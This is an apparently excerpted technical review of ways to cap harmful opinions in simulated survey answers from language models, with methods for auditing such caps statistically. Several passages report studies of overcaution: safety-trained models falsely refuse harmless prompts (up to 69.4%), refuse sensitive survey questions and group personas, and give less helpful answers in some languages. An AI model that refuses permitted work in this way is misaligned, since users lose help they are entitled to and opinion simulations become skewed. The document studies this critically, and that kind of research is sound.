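Correct conditioning multiplies each possible next token's probability by the chance that the finished text will be acceptable if the model chooses that token. As *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) notes, token blocking checks only whether an acceptable ending is possible, not how likely it is. In the example with two openings, the multipliers are 0.2 and 0.9, which give the first opening its correct share of 18%. If harmful endings are instead capped at 1%, each is weighted 1/81 as much as an acceptable one, because the harmful share is 45% before the cap, and the first opening gets 18.9%.

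No one can calculate these chances exactly for a large neural network, so several recent methods estimate them. For rules about the form of a text, Özgü and colleagues train a small model called SHIM. Programs that enforce a grammar already track how much of the grammar a text has completed, and SHIM uses this to predict whether the finished text will be valid. Its training data come from 1,000 unrestricted texts per grammar. Across the grammars tested, the versions that used all of this information had a KL divergence from the correct distribution four to five times lower than plain blocking did, and took at most 1.25 times as long.

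A second group of methods looks ahead with a hidden Markov model instead of the language model. A hidden Markov model is much simpler and moves between a limited number of internal states, so the chances of all possible endings can be added up. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) combine such a model with a description of the permitted patterns. Their method also generates several partial texts in parallel and periodically copies the promising ones. All outputs met the requirement, whereas blocking left about 5% invalid in one format because the text could reach its maximum length unfinished. Looking ahead made generation 3.1 to 10.2 times slower, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model.

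Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, add a bound on the error in estimating what the hidden Markov model would do, for a broad class of patterns. The bound doesn't cover the difference between that model and the language model, which is probably the larger problem for opinions.

Whether an opinion is harmful usually depends on its meaning rather than on a pattern in the text. In those cases the system needs a classifier that judges the text as a whole. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this called SConE. For each likely next token, SConE drafts a continuation, scores it with the classifier, and uses the classifier's gradient to estimate how similar continuations would score. On 400 prompts with ten continuations each, SConE reduced the share of prompts that led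 to a toxic text from 37.25% to 0.25%. Returning the least toxic of several complete texts reduced it to 2.75%. The same classifier guided the generation and measured the result, which probably makes both methods look better than they are.

SConE's estimates are approximate, so it does not guarantee a maximum. It also weights each text by the classifier's probability that the text is acceptable, which has the same effect as a graded limit. If the classifier assigns D a 30% probability of being harmful and A a probability of zero, D keeps 70% of its weight, and A goes from five times as common as D to about seven times. The toxicity experiment did not measure the proportions of the acceptable outputs. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) also reweights the next token by predicted toxicity, using a hidden Markov model that takes information from a neural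 network.

Some methods that claim to impose hard limits impose a penalty instead. *ProSocialAlign* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) describes its first stage as applying hard constraints that eliminate harmful continuations. That stage fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers, calculates how the weights changed, and subtracts a multiple of the largest changes from the original model's weights. The developer chooses the multiple in advance, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the share of harmful answers stays below any particular figure.

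Rejection sampling is therefore hard to improve on for short opinion texts, because it is exact for the given model and takes only 13% more draws on the survey question. Looking ahead is worthwhile when acceptable texts are very rare, or when users see the text as the model writes it and the system can't take back a sentence.

### Refusing instead of drawing again

A system can also replace a rejected draw with a refusal, such as "I can't answer that". This saves computation, but it changes the reported shares. Suppose the system keeps one harmful draw in 12, so that H makes up 1% of everything it returns:

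| | A | B | C | D | H | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing again | 45% | 27% | 18% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| Refusing | 40% | 24% | 16% | 8% | 1% | 11% |
| Refusing, with refusals left out of the count | 44.9% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 9.0% | 1.1% | |

With refusals, each acceptable opinion keeps exactly its survey share, but the forward KL divergence from the survey is 0.298, compared with 0.195 when the system draws again. It is higher because 11 points of probability go to refusals, which no respondent gave. Reverse KL is infinite for the same reason. If an analyst drops the refusals before calculating percentages, the proportions of the acceptable opinions are correct but H exceeds the cap. The developer therefore has to specify whether the 1% cap applies to all outputs or only to answers. If it applies only to answers, the system must keep one harmful draw in 13.5, as it does when it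 draws again.

Differences between groups cause more trouble. If the system keeps one harmful draw in 13.5, members of the group in which 30% choose H refuse 28% of the time, and everyone else refuses 4% of the time. An audience at a simulated town meeting would see one group refuse this question far more often than the others and could easily guess why. Leaving out the refusals reduces the group from 30% of the speakers to 24.4%, the same loss as when the system redraws both the person and the answer.

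Refusals preserve information about the original share of harmful answers, which drawing again removes. With harmful views capped at 1% of actual answers, the refusal rate is about 39% on a question where 40% of people hold the harmful view, and 2% where 3% hold it. A researcher can recover the original share by adding the refusals to the remaining harmful answers, provided that the system refuses for no other reason. But a user who wanted an opinion gets none from one draw in nine on the survey question, and may think the refusals mean that the topic itself is forbidden.

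The system can combine the two approaches by limiting the number of attempts. If it redraws once and refuses only after a second rejection, refusals on the survey question fall from 11.1% to 1.2%. Allowing a third attempt reduces them to 0.14%.

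## How harm detectors and safety training have changed the mix of acceptable views

A cap on free text limits the answers that a harm detector flags, which are not exactly the harmful ones. Lettered answers avoid this problem because the letter identifies the opinion. Suppose 12% of answers state H and 8% state D, and a detector flags 80% of the texts that state H, wrongly flags 25% of those that state D, and flags none that state A, B or C. It then flags 0.80 × 12 = 9.6 points of H and 0.25 × 8 = 2 points of D, or 11.6% of all answers.

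The detector flags 11.6% of answers. Capping these at 1% in total multiplies the probability of each flagged answer by 0.01/0.116 = 0.086 and that of every other answer by 0.99/0.884 = 1.12. H ends up at 3.5% (2.4 × 1.12 + 9.6 × 0.086), well above the cap, because the detector misses some of its answers. D ends up at 6.9% (6 × 1.12 + 2 × 0.086) instead of the 9% a perfect detector would have given it, because some of its answers are wrongly flagged.

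| Detector | A | B | C | D | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 45% | 27% | 18% | 9% | 1% |
| Misses 20% of H | 43.8% | 26.3% | 17.5% | 8.8% | 3.6% |
| Wrongly flags 25% of D | 46.0% | 27.6% | 18.4% | 7.0% | 0.9% |
| Both errors | 44.8% | 26.9% | 17.9% | 6.9% | 3.5% |
| Both errors, cap of zero | 45.2% | 27.1% | 18.1% | 6.8% | 2.7% |
| Misses 20% of H, wrongly flags 25% of every acceptable view | 43.7% | 26.2% | 17.5% | 8.7% | 3.8% |

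Harmful texts that the detector misses keep H's share above the cap, and false alarms reduce D's share. A stricter cap hardly helps, because it doesn't affect the missed texts. A developer who knows the detector's error rates can correct the measured share of H, but that correction doesn't restore D's share.

In the last row, the detector wrongly flags a quarter of the texts expressing each acceptable opinion, and A is still five times as common as D. False alarms distort the mix only when their rate differs between opinions. If *f* is the share of an opinion's texts that the detector flags, a cap of zero multiplies the ratio of A to D by (1 − *f*(A))/(1 − *f*(D)). In the worked case that factor is 1/0.75 = 1.33, so A becomes 6.7 times as common as D.

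A detector can also wrongly flag some opinions more often than others because of who holds them. If half of the people who choose D write in a particular dialect, and the detector wrongly flags half of all texts in that dialect, it flags 25% of the texts from D's supporters without misjudging the opinion itself. Removing the flagged texts reduces the dialect's speakers from half of D's supporters to a third.

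Two broad literature searches found no study that fits a language model to opinion data under an explicit cap on harmful views. Neither search was aimed at that question, so such a study may exist. The available evidence is about penalties, filters and refusals, so applying it to caps requires inference. Findings about detector errors are fairly safe to apply, since a cap would rely on the same kind of detector. It is less safe to apply findings about training that also rewards preferred answers, because a developer can impose a cap without such a reward.

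### Dialects and minority topics in 2021

The clearest early evidence of uneven false alarms comes from attempts to make language models less toxic. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to a medium-sized GPT-2. They trained it further on harmless comments, steered its internal activity with a toxicity classifier, combined its probabilities with a smaller model's, or generated ten texts and kept the least toxic.

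The researchers measured the damage in perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token. Perplexity doubles when a model gives each token, on average, half the probability it gave before. Their test texts included harmless tweets in what they call White-Aligned English and equivalent tweets in African-American English. Because these two sets matched in content, differences in content could not explain the result. A third set of harmless tweets contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

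Steering with the classifier multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. The researchers also varied the strength of the method that combines two models. Perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English without detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting they plotted. That setting is extreme, but the gap widened as strength increased for every method they could measure this way.

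Xu and colleagues trace the damage to the detectors' training data. Annotators who don't know African-American English often label it toxic, and many toxic comments are about minorities, so a classifier learns to associate both the dialect and the identity words with toxicity. This explanation is plausible and rests on earlier studies of such datasets, but the researchers did not test it by retraining with corrected labels. Some of the damage also arose because they trained the classifier on online comments and then used it on tweets.

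In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) removed toxic pages from the training data of a larger model, with 1.4 billion parameters. Their strictest filter kept only 22% of the pages. On harmless prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations would score as toxic fell from 44% to 17%. Checking the original model's finished outputs with a separate classifier instead reduced the chance to 5%.

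The strict training filter raised the model's loss by 0.90 per token on the pages most likely to be toxic and by 0.17 on the pages least likely to be. The second increase was unintended, and it affected some harmless topics more than others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Afterwards, it was worse on the sentences about women. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it. Loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English, which the model already found harder to predict, than on tweets in White-Aligned English.

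The same study found that after strong detoxification, human raters judged most of the outputs with high toxicity scores to be harmless. Of the most strictly filtered model's outputs that still scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". In the worked case, suppose a developer removes everything that one detector flags, then checks the result with a second detector that has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently. The removal would also raise the share of false alarms among the second detector's flags, from 17% to 44%, because much less H is left to find.

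When Welbl and colleagues gave the strictly filtered model prompts in African-American English, the automatic scorer flagged toxic continuations for 22% of them, compared with 14% for White-Aligned prompts. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors about as large as the scores, so the apparent difference probably came from bias in the scorer. A developer who tightened the limit until the scorer rated both dialects equally would have removed harmless text.

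None of these figures measures how often a model states an opinion, and loss can be a poor guide to that. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts at least a fraction ε of texts, it can raise the loss on a text of *n* tokens by at most −(ln ε)/*n* per token. Suppose filtering makes D ten times rarer without changing how people word it. The loss on a 50-token text that states D rises by only (ln 10)/50 = 0.046 per token. For their own output filter, the researchers measured increases of 0.09 to 0.13 across all groups. These increases look small and even, but they would be compatible with some topics becoming much rarer. Loss can also rise because a model has become worse at writing a dialect, even if it states each opinion as often as before.

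### Refusals that fall unevenly

Newer chat models refuse more often than they produce broken text, and their training examples heavily affect how often they refuse harmless requests. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to respond safely in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. They built their prompts from forum posts, tested each version of the model on 12,500 harmless and 12,500 harmful prompts, and used automatic classifiers to rate the responses.

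| Training | Toxic responses to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 0.2% |
| Imitating good responses | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| Imitation, then labelled examples including harmless prompts | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| Imitation, then labelled examples from harmful prompts only | 8.4% | 30.6% |
| Imitation, then direct preference optimization | 8.1% | 24.0% |
| Direct preference optimization alone | 7.4% | 69.4% |

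The third and fourth rows use the same training method and differ in whether harmless prompts were included. Leaving them out lowered toxicity by 0.3 percentage points and raised false refusals by nearly 30 points. Direct preference optimization did poorly here because it needs pairs of answers, and the researchers had pairs only for harmful prompts. A developer who trains a model to avoid H would likewise need many examples in which stating D is correct, because D is the opinion the model is most likely to confuse with H.

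Safety training can also make a model less helpful to speakers of one language than to speakers of another. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four safety-trained models with versions that had most of their refusal behaviour removed. The prompts were harmless but looked dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Another model judged which of the two answers was more helpful. The researchers measured the loss of helpfulness from safety training as the share of comparisons that the modified version won, in English and five other languages.

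The penalty was higher outside English by 19.3 percentage points for Gemma-3, 10.9 points for Qwen2.5 and only 0.6 points for Llama-3.3. For Qwen3 it was 10.3 points lower outside English, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to safety training that takes effect less often in other languages. The paper's claim that the penalty is consistently higher for speakers of other languages therefore holds clearly for two of the four models.

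They also repeated the comparison with ordinary prompts that do not look dangerous, a control that many studies of safety training lack. The gap fell from 19.3 to 6.2 points for Gemma-3 and vanished for Qwen2.5. Most of the unevenness therefore came from prompts near the safety boundary rather than from a general difference in ability between languages. Restricting the comparison to answers of similar length reduced both gaps by only about 30%.

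A further test compared two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model trained on the same 60,000 instructions in several languages. One version also received 20,000 ordinary instructions, and the other received 20,000 English safety examples. The safety examples were worse for English users than for others. The version without them won 57.9% of comparisons in English and an average of 41.6% in four other languages. The two sets of extra data differed in language as well as subject, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the safety content. But additional English practice should have improved the safety-trained model's English answers, which makes it harder to attribute its weaker results in English to the difference in language.

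Refusals accounted for only part of the loss. On two of the three sets of prompts, the safety-trained models refused hardly more often than their counterparts, and most of the loss came from answers with less usable information. Counting refusals would miss a model that still states D, but vaguely.

Refusals can also depend on whom the model is asked to represent. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) reports that two small versions of Llama 3.2 often refused to answer survey questions in the role of a particular identity group. Dropping those refusals would shrink the group's share of the total, as in the simulated town meeting.

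Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest data on opinion questions in *The Alignment Veto*, which asked 26 models to answer 864 survey questions for 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of sensitive questions, on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance, and 12.4% of harmless ones. Questions about LGBTQ+ people had the highest refusal rate of any topic, at 42%. Palestine had the highest rate of any country, at 35%, even though the models' answers for it were the most accurate.

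A topic's refusal rate doesn't show which side of the question the refusals remove. If a model declines half the requests to state one view but none to state the opposing view, the overall rate looks moderate while the balance of opinions shifts sharply. Measuring the effect on viewpoints requires separate refusal rates for opposing answers to the same question, or a way to find out what the model would have answered had it not refused.

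### Removing a harmful view and narrowing everything

Harmful answers can become rarer even if training didn't target them, because training on human preferences makes any minority opinion rarer. It magnifies slight preferences, as the small reward for A did in the earlier example. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that if the original model gives two answers equally often, the trained model gives each in proportion to the share of people who prefer it, raised to the power of 1/β, where β is the KL weight. For two such answers that are both harmless, a 60 to 40 split in preferences and a β of 0.1 give odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives the more popular answer 98% of the time.

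The next table compares such narrowing with a cap on the survey question. The narrowing in the table raises every survey share to the fourth power and renormalizes, an artificial but fairly mild version of the effect.

| | A | B | C | D | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 40% | 24% | 16% | 8% | 12% |
| 1% cap on H | 45% | 27% | 18% | 9% | 1% |
| Narrowing only | 85.8% | 11.1% | 2.2% | 0.14% | 0.7% |

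The narrowed model meets the 1% limit without any information about which answer is harmful. It has also almost eliminated D, so A is now 625 times as common. Someone who checked only H would prefer this model to the properly capped one.

One way to tell narrowing from a cap is to look at questions where the harmful view is the most popular. If H had 40% in the survey and A had 12%, the same narrowing would raise H to 86%, while a cap would still hold it at 1%. Questions with no harmful answer also help, because only narrowing changes the mix of answers to them. The most convincing test is to train two models on data that differ only in the harmful examples. In the study by Yoon and colleagues, ordinary prompts serve as the harmless control, and in the study by Lim and colleagues, matched versions isolate the effect of harmless examples, but neither study measured opinion shares.

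Comparing a raw model with a finished assistant can't separate the effects of safety training from those of general preference training, because assistant training includes both. Grief-Albert and colleagues made such a comparison on economic questions and found emulation less accurate after assistant training. Economic questions are rarely about prejudice, so narrowing or a change of style seems a more likely cause than safety training, but the comparison can't confirm this.

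A model's output can become narrower even when little harmful content is removed. *UniDetox* (2025) compares ways of reducing toxicity in several open models, including placing a safety instruction before the prompt. The instruction reduced toxicity slightly in one model and had no real effect in the others, but it made the generated texts considerably less varied. A developer who relies on such an instruction could lose acceptable opinions while keeping most of H.

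Refusing some prompts can leave a model's other answers almost unchanged. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) tests models on several kinds of task that can reveal stereotypes. On decision-making tasks, safety-aligned models refused 16.1% of prompts but chose the stereotypical option in 98% of the answers they gave. On question answering, one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, chose it only 15.6% of the time. A limit checked on one kind of task might therefore fail on another.

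Preference training need not narrow a model as much as the formula suggests. A larger β reduces the narrowing, but *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that it also keeps the model closer to the original, which people like less. This trade-off matters less for a model of public opinion, because its purpose is to match a survey rather than to please users.

*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the variety of arguments that models gave for different values before and after alignment. Variety stayed about the same or fell slightly for most models, and it rose slightly for Mistral-7B on one of the two datasets. The study estimated variety from how well the texts compress, so a model could score well by giving many different arguments for one view and none for another. The result suggests that alignment preserves most of the variety in wording and reasoning,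 but it is little evidence about the shares of opinions.

### Opinion distributions before and after training

When a model declined to answer, Zahraei and colleagues took the probabilities it gave to the permitted answer options at that point and rescaled them to add up to one. They then compared this withheld distribution with the real survey. On the 29 sensitive questions, the withheld distributions were closer to the human answers than the models' freely given answers were, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.259 compared with 0.320. Nineteen of the 23 models with alignment training showed the same pattern in their average scores.

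The researchers also followed one model, OLMo-32B, through its training. It refused 9.3% of sensitive questions after supervised training, 18.6% after direct preference optimization and 35.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the answers it did give was 0.599, 0.670 and 0.667 at those stages. Because accuracy did not fall as refusals rose, the researchers conclude that alignment blocks opinions at the output without erasing them. Experiments that changed the models' internal activity supported this view. When the models were made less likely to refuse, they gave the answers that the withheld distributions had predicted.

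The comparison between withheld and given answers has a weakness, since the two come from different questions. If a model refuses questions on which public opinion is lopsided and easy to predict, the withheld distributions will look better for that reason alone. The researchers also tried a wider set of 222 questions that three language models had rated as sensitive. The difference in average accuracy disappeared on this wider set, but the difference in the shape of the distributions persisted on the added questions for most of the instruction-trained models. They take this as a sign that the effect is confined to the few topics that safety training targets.

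A developer with a cap also doesn't always want a closer match to the survey. On questions about whether homosexuality or violence within marriage is acceptable, the developer may count many of the public's answers as harmful. The study measures distance from the whole public, so it can't show whether refusals mostly held back H or also held back acceptable views such as D. Its method could show this if someone first sorted the survey answers into harmful and acceptable ones.

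Safety training does not always cause heavy refusal. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on the sensitive questions and refused them barely more often than harmless ones. ALLaM-7B, which specializes in Arabic, had the largest gap between the two refusal rates, at 37.6 percentage points. Among the models with published sizes, size did not predict the gap.

Asking the model how an average person from a country would answer, instead of asking it to play that person, reduced refusals and brought the answers closer to the national average. But it also narrowed their spread, and the divergence from the full human distribution rose from 0.435 to 0.451. This is another case where average accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model reproduces opinions.

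Simulated survey answers also lean towards socially desirable options. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* compared three models' answers with the 2020 American National Election Studies survey and found that all three gave desirable answers too often on average. Llama-8B had the largest bias. It concentrated its answers on the desirable option for questions about refugees, health insurance and gay marriage, where real respondents were more divided. This bias may come from safety training, but it could equally come from the texts the models learned from or from a general narrowing of their answers, because the baseline comparison included no versions of the same models without safety training.

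Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, compared the same models with and without their refusal behaviour and found mixed results. Using a 2024 election survey from Taiwan, they gave each model a respondent's answers to 28 questions and had it predict the same person's answers to 14 others. They then divided the spread (standard deviation) of the predicted answers by the spread of the real ones, so a value below 1 means the model's answers varied less than the real ones.

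| Model | Spread with refusal training | Spread with refusals removed | Correct with refusal training | Correct with refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.85 | 0.90 | 51.3% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.84 | 0.76 | 52.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma3 27B | 0.67 | 0.45 | 47.6% | 45.4% |

Removing the effect of safety training widened one model's distribution slightly and narrowed the other two, one of them by a third. If safety training were the main cause of narrow distributions, all three should have widened. Ku and colleagues conclude that refusal training helped to preserve variety in Gemma3. The narrowing could also be due to damage from the removal, since all three models became less accurate, though Qwen3.5 only barely. A model with its refusals removed differs from one that never had safety training, which limits how much the experiment can show about either.

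Removing refusals had opposite effects on the two models' accuracy on the most sensitive question, which asks about independence from or unification with China. Accuracy fell from 28.2% to 18.6% for gpt-oss and rose from 12.0% to 18.5% for Gemma3. A developer therefore can't assume that safety training has had the same effect on two models, even for one question in one population.

The study also included a random forest, a conventional statistical model with no safety training, which learned from other respondents to the same survey. Its predictions had a spread of 0.72, narrower than those of two of the three original language models, probably because best guesses vary less from person to person than real answers do. On the invented survey question, a model that always made its best guess and knew nothing about individual respondents would answer A every time. Average spread can also hide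 large errors in both directions. On the China question, gpt-oss's answers were 24% more spread out than the real ones, but on a question about whether a strong leader should be able to ignore parliament, their spread was only a third of the real one.

Narrow opinion distributions therefore have several causes besides the suppression of harmful views, and some are present before any safety training. A developer who finds that D is too rare in a capped model should first check the same model fitted without the cap, because D may be too rare there as well.

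## Testing the limit and measuring the distortion of the rest

Testing a cap on harmful answers takes far fewer answers than measuring distortion in the other opinions. If a developer draws 299 independent answers to a question and none is harmful, the result supports a harmful rate below 1% at 95% confidence. Measuring the ratio of A to D to within about 10% takes roughly 5,100 answers. A model can pass an audit that measures only H and still give D half as often as it should.

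### How many answers to draw

If a model gives harmful answers with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent draws contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 299, that chance is just under 5%. A model at or above the cap would therefore pass less than one time in twenty, which is what 95% confidence means here. For a cap *c* and an accepted chance of error α, the developer needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-c)}$$

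draws without a harmful answer. With α at 5%, a 1% cap takes 299, a 0.1% cap 2,995 and a 0.01% cap 29,956. Each draw should start a new conversation with the same settings as the product, because answers that influence one another are not independent.

Surgeons face the same problem with complications they have not yet seen. A complication absent from *n* operations may still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*).

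When some answers are harmful, the developer needs an exact binomial limit, which statisticians call a Clopper–Pearson limit. For *x* harmful answers in *n* draws, the upper limit *u* solves

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}u^k(1-u)^{n-k}=\alpha$$

One harmful answer in 299 gives an upper limit of 1.58%, so the model fails the test of a 1% cap even though its observed share is only 0.33%. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) apply a two-sided interval to a model's answers to a single prompt. This interval splits α between an upper and a lower limit, so passing a 1% cap with no harmful answers would take 368 draws. A cap needs only the upper limit, for which 299 draws are enough. The two-sided interval is useful for describing the rate. Ten harmful answers in 1,000 give an interval from 0.48% to 1.83%, so an observed share of 1%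 is weak evidence that the model meets a 1% cap.

The usual confidence interval, based on the normal curve, doesn't work here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that its width shrinks to zero as the observed rate approaches zero, so a single harmless answer would seem to prove that the model is never harmful. Exact intervals are slightly too wide. In simulations with a true rate of one in a million, *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) found that 95% exact intervals contained the true rate 95.6% to 97.2% of the time.

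An upper limit is also a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious limits can backfire in later calculations, and recommends combining the data with what is already known about the rate. A company whose model passes the 299-draw test and gives a million answers a day should not plan for 10,000 harmful ones, because the true number may be close to zero. The upper limit is still the right figure for a promise about the maximum.

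Testing many questions creates more chances for error. If a model slightly exceeds the cap on all of 100 questions, about five will pass anyway. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of questions, here from 5% to 0.05%. This works even if the results are related, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances. Each question then requires 757 clean draws, or 75,700 in total. The rule of three can't give this number because it applies only to 95% confidence, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives as a reason to use the exact formula.

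Testing several versions of a model requires the same correction. If ten versions each have a harmful share of exactly 1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes the 299-draw test. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) handles this when choosing among candidate prompts for a harm detector, by dividing the allowed error among the candidates and testing them on examples kept out of training. Dividing the error this way, a developer with ten versions would need 528 draws for each.

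### Reading probabilities instead of sampling

For lettered answers, the developer can read the probability of H instead of sampling. The figure is valid only for the exact prompt, including the order of the options and any group it names, and only if the product draws the letter directly from those probabilities. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of H depends on that reasoning, so the developer has to estimate it by sampling.

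Test results also depend on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities. Nazeri and colleagues sampled the same model on the same prompt and found no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. On the survey question, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 would change capped shares of 45, 27, 18, 9 and 1 to 53.9, 26.0, 14.6, 5.4 and 0.2. An audit at the lower temperature would therefore understate H and overstate the ratio of A to D.

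Free text has too many possible outputs to check them all, so Nazeri and colleagues search for likely harmful texts and add up their probabilities. The sum can never exceed the true harmful share, so it can prove that a model exceeds a cap, but not that the model stays within it.

Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed to test very low caps. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply it by sampling answers from a version of the model altered to be harmful more often. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates around 0.01%. The method needs access to the model's weights and does not give an exact upper limit on the rate. Ordinary sampling is the better choice for a 1% cap because so few answers are needed.

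### Leaving a safety margin

A model whose true harmful share is 0.2%, a fifth of the cap, passes the 299-draw test only 55% of the time. A test that uses a larger sample and allows a few harmful answers passes such models more often, while still passing a model at the cap no more than 5% of the time.

| Draws | Harmful answers allowed | Chance of passing if the true share is 0.2% | Chance of passing if the true share is 0.5% |
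|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 55% | 22% |
| 473 | 1 | 76% | 32% |
| 628 | 2 | 87% | 39% |
| 773 | 3 | 93% | 46% |
| 913 | 4 | 96% | 52% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 98% | 57% |

The alternative is to set a lower internal limit. A model passes the 299-draw test 95% of the time only if its true harmful share is about 0.017% or less, roughly a sixtieth of the cap. An internal limit of 0.2% with 913 draws seems more practical, and lowering H to 0.2% barely changes the ideal shares of the acceptable opinions.

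The developer has to choose the row before drawing. If the developer plans 299 draws, finds one harmful answer and then extends the sample to 473, a model at the cap has a 7.6% chance of passing. A model can also fail the test without exceeding the cap. With 299 draws, one to six harmful answers are consistent with a true share above or below 1%, and it takes seven to show at 95% confidence that the model exceeds the cap.

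### Correcting for detector error

People can read and label 299 answers, but 75,700 would normally go to a harm detector. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it leaves unflagged. If the true harmful share is π, the flagged share is

$$p^*=\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)$$

If 1% of answers are harmful, a detector with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags about 2.8% of all answers. Harmful answers account for 0.8 percentage points of that and false alarms for 1.98, so about seven in ten flags are false alarms. The detector would flag 2% of answers even from a model that never gave a harmful one, and the chance of seeing no flags in 299 draws from that model is about 1 in 420.

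Epidemiologists have the same trouble with imperfect medical tests. They solve the equation for π, which gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\hat\pi=\frac{p^*+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

In the example this is 0.0078/0.78 = 1%. The two error rates come from answers that people have labelled by hand. The detector's results on the harmful ones give an estimate of sensitivity, and its results on the acceptable ones give an estimate of specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include the uncertainty of both estimates when they calculate an interval. Writing *a* for sensitivity, *b* for specificity, *n* for the number of tested answers, and *m*_H and *m*_G for the numbers of labelled harmful and acceptable answers, the variance is approximately

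$$\frac{1}{(a+b-1)^2}\left[\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{n}+\pi^2\frac{a(1-a)}{m_H}+(1-\pi)^2\frac{b(1-b)}{m_G}\right]$$

When harm is rare, the last term matters most. With 10,000 tested answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, nearly twice the harmful share itself. Labelling 10,000 acceptable answers instead of 100 reduces it to 0.28 points. For a fixed number of labels, the variance is lowest with about 35 acceptable answers for each harmful one. (A shortcut that Lee and colleagues offer would suggest 11, because it assumes an accurate detector, whose flagged share is close to the true one.)

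A small labelled sample can make a corrected estimate very imprecise. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, corrected the results of a rapid HIV test given to 225 pregnant women. The test was positive for 5.3% of them, and the corrected estimate was 2.4% with a standard error of 3.7 points. Most of that uncertainty came from the test's specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

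*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the interval Rogan and Gladen originally proposed performs poorly. Resampling is a simple replacement. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the researchers recalculated the estimate 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sensitivity and specificity based on the 164 pairs of texts they had labelled.

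For a single question, labelling 299 answers by hand is cheaper and more reliable than correcting a detector's estimate. Lee and colleagues compare correcting a detector with using the same number of hand labels directly on the model's answers. Under their formula, with a true share of 1% and the error rates above, direct labelling has a variance about 3.5 times lower, even if the detector checks unlimited answers for free. The detector would need a specificity above roughly 99.5% to do better.

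For 100 questions, a detector can screen the answers and people can read every one it flags. This removes the false alarms, so the only detector errors left are the harmful answers it misses. If the detector catches 80% of harmful answers, a true share of 1% becomes a confirmed share of 0.8%. Ruling out a true share of 1% then takes 373 draws with no confirmed harm for one question, or 947 per question for 100 questions. If the model rarely gives harmful answers, people would have to read about 1,900 of the 94,700 answers.

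This plan depends on a good estimate of sensitivity, which is hard to get because labelled harmful answers are scarce. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that if a detector catches 88% of 30 harmful examples, its true sensitivity could be from 72% to 95.5%. The developer should plan with the low end of that range. Without any hand labels, a count of zero flags has no clear meaning. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested an automatic judge that caught about a fifth of the failure patterns in a commercial system, and concludes that a 0% rate reported by a judge puts no bound on the true rate.

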